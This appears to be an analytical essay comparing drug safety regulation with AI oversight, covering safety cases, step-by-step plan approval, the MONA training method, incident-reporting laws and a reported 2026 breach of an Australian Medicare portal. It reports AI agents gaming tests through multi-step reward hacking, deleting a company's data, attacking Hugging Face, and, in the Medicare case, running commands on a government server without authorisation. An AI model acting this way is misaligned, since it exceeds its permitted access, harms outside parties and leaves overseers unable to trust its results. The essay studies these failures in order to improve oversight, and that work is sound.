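Barrett and colleagues based their recommendation on an exercise about a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI model to write software for robots that work alongside people. They tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model. DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, and it covered only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Even if the argument was sound for Google, RobotCorp could not have used it to determine whether losses would stay below that limit. The exercise shows a gap in the available documents, but it cannot show how often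 that gap leads to accidents.

Aviation has had accidents of this kind. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, and pilots did not know about the differences. Two fatal crashes followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for well over a year.

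A safety application condition for a coding agent might be that it can delete storage only if the backups are on a separate volume. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to describe the known ways a model fails. Customers could then anticipate problems in untested combinations, as doctors do when a drug is labelled as a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. The evidence should apply to an identified version and set-up of the model, because an update could make the evidence out of date.

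Publishing the conditions may not change much, just as stronger warnings on cisapride's label hardly changed prescribing. But a company can also program its systems to refuse a command that breaks a condition. Such refusals can do harm, though, as in the warfarin alert trial, where they delayed treatment.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Many patients take the same drug combinations, so researchers have some chance of tracing a harm to its cause. A plan to move one company's database, however, may run only once. If it fails, the company has lost its records, and nobody will run the same plan again. But other plans use the same tools. Thousands of companies may use the same deletion command, so a report of one failure could warn the others.

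Doctors also choose medicines differently from how AI agents choose the steps of a plan. Doctors usually prescribe each drug for a particular condition, and they do not search through thousands of combinations for the one with the highest score. Developers often train AI agents by rewarding good results, so an agent can learn combinations of steps that score well for reasons nobody intended.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the plans that pass every single-step check contains a harmful combination. If a company picked one of these plans at random, its risk would be 0.01%. Now suppose that software generates 10,000 of them and picks the one that finishes fastest, and that the harmful plans are always the fastest because they skip precautions. The chance of choosing a harmful plan is then the chance that there is at least one among the 10,000:

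1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This can happen even if the agent intends no harm. A safety record based on ordinary plans could therefore make plans that software has selected for performance look much safer than they are.

Plans also have an advantage over drug combinations, because a company can sometimes examine the whole plan before carrying it out. It could run the migration on a copy of the database and check whether any records are lost. It could also move 1% of its customers first, or keep the old system for a month after the change. Doctors cannot test ten medicines on a copy of a patient, and computer models of the body, the closest substitute, cover only some kinds of interaction.

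This advantage shrinks when an agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, because there is no complete plan to test. A test copy may also differ from the real system or have an unexpected connection to it, as PocketOS discovered in the latter case.

In both medicine and engineering, people sometimes know about a hazard and do not act on it, and better analysis of combinations would not solve that problem. Kroll and colleagues argue that this happened before disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for organisational, political and economic reasons. The same was true of sorivudine and, to some extent, mibefradil. A company in a hurry could run an AI's plan even after a reviewer had found that two of its steps were dangerous together.

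### The best case for approving steps

Step-by-step approval looks strongest when developers use it to train an agent as well as to check its plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, aimed at preventing multi-step reward hacking. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy, and at least two of its steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that score, just as a rule with two preconditions applies only when both are met.

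In ordinary training, an agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. If an early action makes a later trick possible, the reward for the trick reinforces both. MONA removes the later rewards from the calculation. The agent instead learns to maximise

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness

The agent now gets no extra reward for an early action that makes possible a trick the overseer did not foresee. It can still learn long plans, but only ones made up of steps whose value the overseer can see.

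Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. The model first wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could pass without properly solving the task. With MONA, it scored lower on the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. They repeated the training ten times with each method.

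Under MONA, training no longer favours steps for combined effects that the overseer cannot see, which makes plan steps more like medicines. Steps can still have such effects by accident. In the backup example, an overseer who missed the connection between the two steps would give both a good rating.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It does not stop an agent from getting approval through a single misleading action, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also gives up good strategies that people do not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer rating each move would probably have discouraged it. The experiments with language models had only two steps each. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method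 for the systems of that time, whose dangers they considered limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

Developers who combine MONA with contracts would also need to be careful about how they use the contracts' checks. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking, which MONA is meant to prevent, can return if the overseer's ratings depend on what happened after each action. Contracts do check what happened, but only to decide whether the next step may run. If developers also used those checks as rewards in training, they could bring back the reward hacking.

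Even without special training, a person who approves steps one at a time can catch an action that is dangerous by itself, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's data, and can stop a plan partway through. They may also be able to judge each of 100 steps even if no one can judge the whole plan.

However, 100 approvals can make the plan look safe when nobody has considered how its steps affect each other. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully after dozens of harmless requests, as doctors do with alerts. A company could limit both problems by letting software approve routine, reversible steps and asking people only about those that are hard to undo. In the migration plan, the reviewer would then read only two requests, to delete the backups and to overwrite the database, and would be much more likely to notice the connection.

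## Monitoring AI systems after deployment

Monitoring drugs after approval catches some of the harmful combinations that trials miss. Reports of AI incidents could similarly catch harmful combinations of steps that a reviewer misses. By late 2026, the EU and a few US states had passed laws that require AI companies to report incidents, but these laws mostly cover severe harms, and part of the EU's version has little effect yet.

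### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Article 72 requires companies that provide these systems to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems, an unusually direct rule about combinations. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, and lets them send an incomplete report first and add details later.

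In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety law. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the definition applies. Before the change became final, Pinsent Masons, another law firm, listed monitoring and incident reporting among the delayed duties. The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to a timeline by the privacy think tank FPF (2026).

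A separate rule already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, and several US states have acted or plan to.

| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
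| EU, most powerful general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developers | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | A state oversight office | 72 hours |
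| Voluntary databases | Anyone | Harms and near misses | The database's editors | No deadline |

California's law, SB 53, counts four kinds of event as incidents. Three require actual harm: a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

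The best-known voluntary collection is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and editors check it, usually against news stories. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that finds news reports automatically. Both depend heavily on news coverage, so they will miss most failures that companies fix quietly.

### The missing record of combinations

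Drug surveillance has many gaps, but it has most of the basic parts that AI surveillance still lacks.

| What surveillance needs | Medicines | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A common vocabulary of harms | MedDRA terms | Several competing schemes, and a different legal definition in each place |
| A product identifier | Ingredient, brand and often batch number | A model name, though developers update models and test some that have no public name |
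| A record of what else was in use | The patient's other medicines, often incomplete | No standard field |
| The number of users | Prescriptions and health records | Usage logs that companies keep private |
| Power to withdraw | Regulators can suspend or withdraw a drug | The Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market; California can seek fines |

The vocabulary is the easiest to fix. Regulators could adopt the 29 common criteria for describing an AI incident that the OECD proposed in 2025, or similar ones.

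A more serious problem is the lack of a record of what else was in use. A useful report on the PocketOS deletion would include the model, the coding tool that ran it, the cloud provider's deletion command, the agent's access, and the fact that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. If 20 models can each work with 500 tools at 10 levels of permission, there are 100,000 possible set-ups. A report that names only the model leaves 5,000 of them possible.

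SB 53 requires California's reporting system to collect the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could mention tools and permissions in the description, but analysts could not easily count those mentions, and they need counts to notice that a model causes trouble only with a particular tool.

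*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that companies record the evidence an agent used for each action, how uncertain it was and which rule authorised the action. These records are intended for auditing, but they would also supply much of what incident reports now lack. The article is a perspective piece, so it does not test whether such records would help anyone find a harmful combination.

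AI companies have a large advantage over doctors because they can log everything an agent does and search the log years later, while a hospital cannot go back and observe a patient it never examined. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched its records of earlier agent activity. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

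Suppose Anthropic checked 300 million transcripts and its search would have caught every such breach. By the 3/n formula used earlier for drug trials, the true rate is probably no higher than 1 in 100 million. If the search would have caught only one breach in ten, the limit rises to 1 in 10 million. Either figure could be misleading if most of the transcripts came from systems with no internet access, because those systems could not have breached a website. Outsiders cannot check how many did without the company's logs.

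Companies can also withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own computers, much faster than pharmacies can return a drug. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

### Ninety-seven days from breach to announcement

A case in Australia shows what takes up the time between an incident and a warning. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent and had asked it to research medical spending. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files.

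Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the details by date, drawing on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

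| Stage, in Australian time | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to an email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Prime minister's office to public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the first delay may have been somewhat shorter and the second longer by the same amount.

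A legal deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because such deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. Under the FDA's 15-day limit for drug companies, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Even a 48-hour limit would have left 56 days between the breach and the email. To shorten the first delay, the company has to monitor its agents while they work.

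OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review older incidents. The government's systems had not detected it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would ask why. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Information Age adds that Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Drug companies know where to send a report and in what format, and a similar arrangement for AI companies would probably have saved several days here.

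OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training and tests. The News International reports that the company told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which suggests that much of the original delay was avoidable.

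No reporting law described above would clearly have covered the Medicare breach. Nobody died or was injured, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The EU's and California's definitions mostly require much more serious harm. Kwon described the company's disclosures as voluntary.

### Should AI need approval like a drug?

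Several groups have proposed that AI regulation borrow the approval stage of drug regulation as well as its reporting. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers should have to prove that their most capable models are safe, with regulators checking the evidence at several points, including after release. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American AI Now Institute, described the FDA's control over market entry as the agency's strongest power, partly because it makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have no reason to collect.

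Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They think approval would fit AI badly if regulators simply copied it, because the product is hard to define and nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate their probabilities. The harms may also spread to people who never used the system, and many companies shape the system between training and use. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval later, but suggest that regulators first learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and wait for better tests.

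Their point about the product seems the strongest. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, while an AI model with access to a company's files and payments can do harm that the same model in a chat window cannot. Regulators could approve a model for specific tools and permissions, as they approve a drug for a specific disease. But doctors can legally prescribe a drug for other diseases, and AI users would surely go beyond the approved uses too. An approval also needs a document that can be corrected when new evidence appears, like a drug's label. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model to use as a basis for their own.

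AI companies have changed their positions on regulation more than once. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By October 2026 OpenAI supported mandatory incident reports, a weaker rule than a licence.

Australia is moving in that direction. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour, so a case like the Medicare breach could be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The government also plans a regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and may require companies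 to allow independent evaluation of their models. It has not said that companies would need a licence before releasing a model. It plans to introduce the law in 2027 and has not published the review's findings.

More reports and audits would not necessarily make AI safer. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often carry out risk-reduction rituals without checking whether they prevent accidents. An AI regulator could receive thousands of reports and still learn little if it lacks the staff or authority to act on them.

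### Harms that come too late to learn from

Monitoring can correct a mistaken approval if people survive the harm, notice it and see it often enough to work out the cause. Drug side effects usually meet these conditions, though sometimes only after many patients have suffered. Harms from AI may not meet one or more of them.

The institutions that respond to failures have to survive the first ones, because regulators seldom act on one case. Suppose a regulator needs three reports before it restricts a product, and people report 6% of cases, as in the review of drug side effects described earlier. The regulator will then act after about 50 cases. If a drug injures one patient at a time, this harm is bad but limited. If an AI system causes $1 billion of damage each time, people would report every case, but three cases would still cause $3 billion of damage. And if the first failure destroyed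 the institutions that were supposed to respond, they could not act on any reports.

People can also fail to notice a harm, or explain it away. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. People discounted the early incidents because they were overconfident in the machine's design. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most worrying AI failures look like ordinary work, arise from several components together, build up over time and weaken the checks that should catch them. For example, if a hospital used an AI system to summarise incident reports and the system tended to leave out software faults, the safety team would see fewer of the faults it most needed to know about.

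Rare failures give users little reason to be careful. If an agent fails badly once in 10,000 tasks and an employee gives it 1,250 tasks a year, the employee has an 88% chance (0.9999¹²⁵⁰) of going a year without a bad failure. Most employees would reasonably conclude from experience that the agent was reliable. Kasneci and Kasneci call the resulting gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". Terfenadine stayed on sale for more than seven years after the first published case, but developers replace AI models often, so a model may be gone long before investigators have enough cases to understand it.

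With staged release, developers don't have to wait for a disaster to learn about a system's risks. They give the system to a few users with limited permissions and expand only when the results are good. After 3,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents is probably below 1 in 1,000, and after 3 million, below 1 in a million. But these figures apply only to the permissions the agent had at the time. If one group of users lets it browse the internet and another lets it make payments, neither group's record covers an agent that does both. The stages also need to start inside the company, since the agent that breached Medicare had not been released to anyone.

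Near misses are the other source of early evidence. If 1 in every 100 incidents of some kind is severe, the chance that at least ten harmless ones come first is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so a regulator who heard about all of them would usually have plenty of warning. If people reported only 6% of the harmless ones, the chance of receiving at least ten reports before the first severe incident would fall to about 21%.

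Aviation has shown that people will report near misses when it is safe to do so. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others since 1976, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. Australia's review suggested similar protection for AI companies that disclose near misses. It also suggested considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government could do both, but a company that fears prosecution will be reluctant to describe how its agent nearly caused a disaster. The protection would therefore have to be clear and come first.

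The Medicare breach was a near miss that came before the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, but the company found it only after the attack prompted it to look. If OpenAI had noticed in June that an agent in testing was breaking into outside systems, it would have had a few weeks to tighten its controls. Nobody can say whether that would have prevented the July attack, which may have had a different cause.
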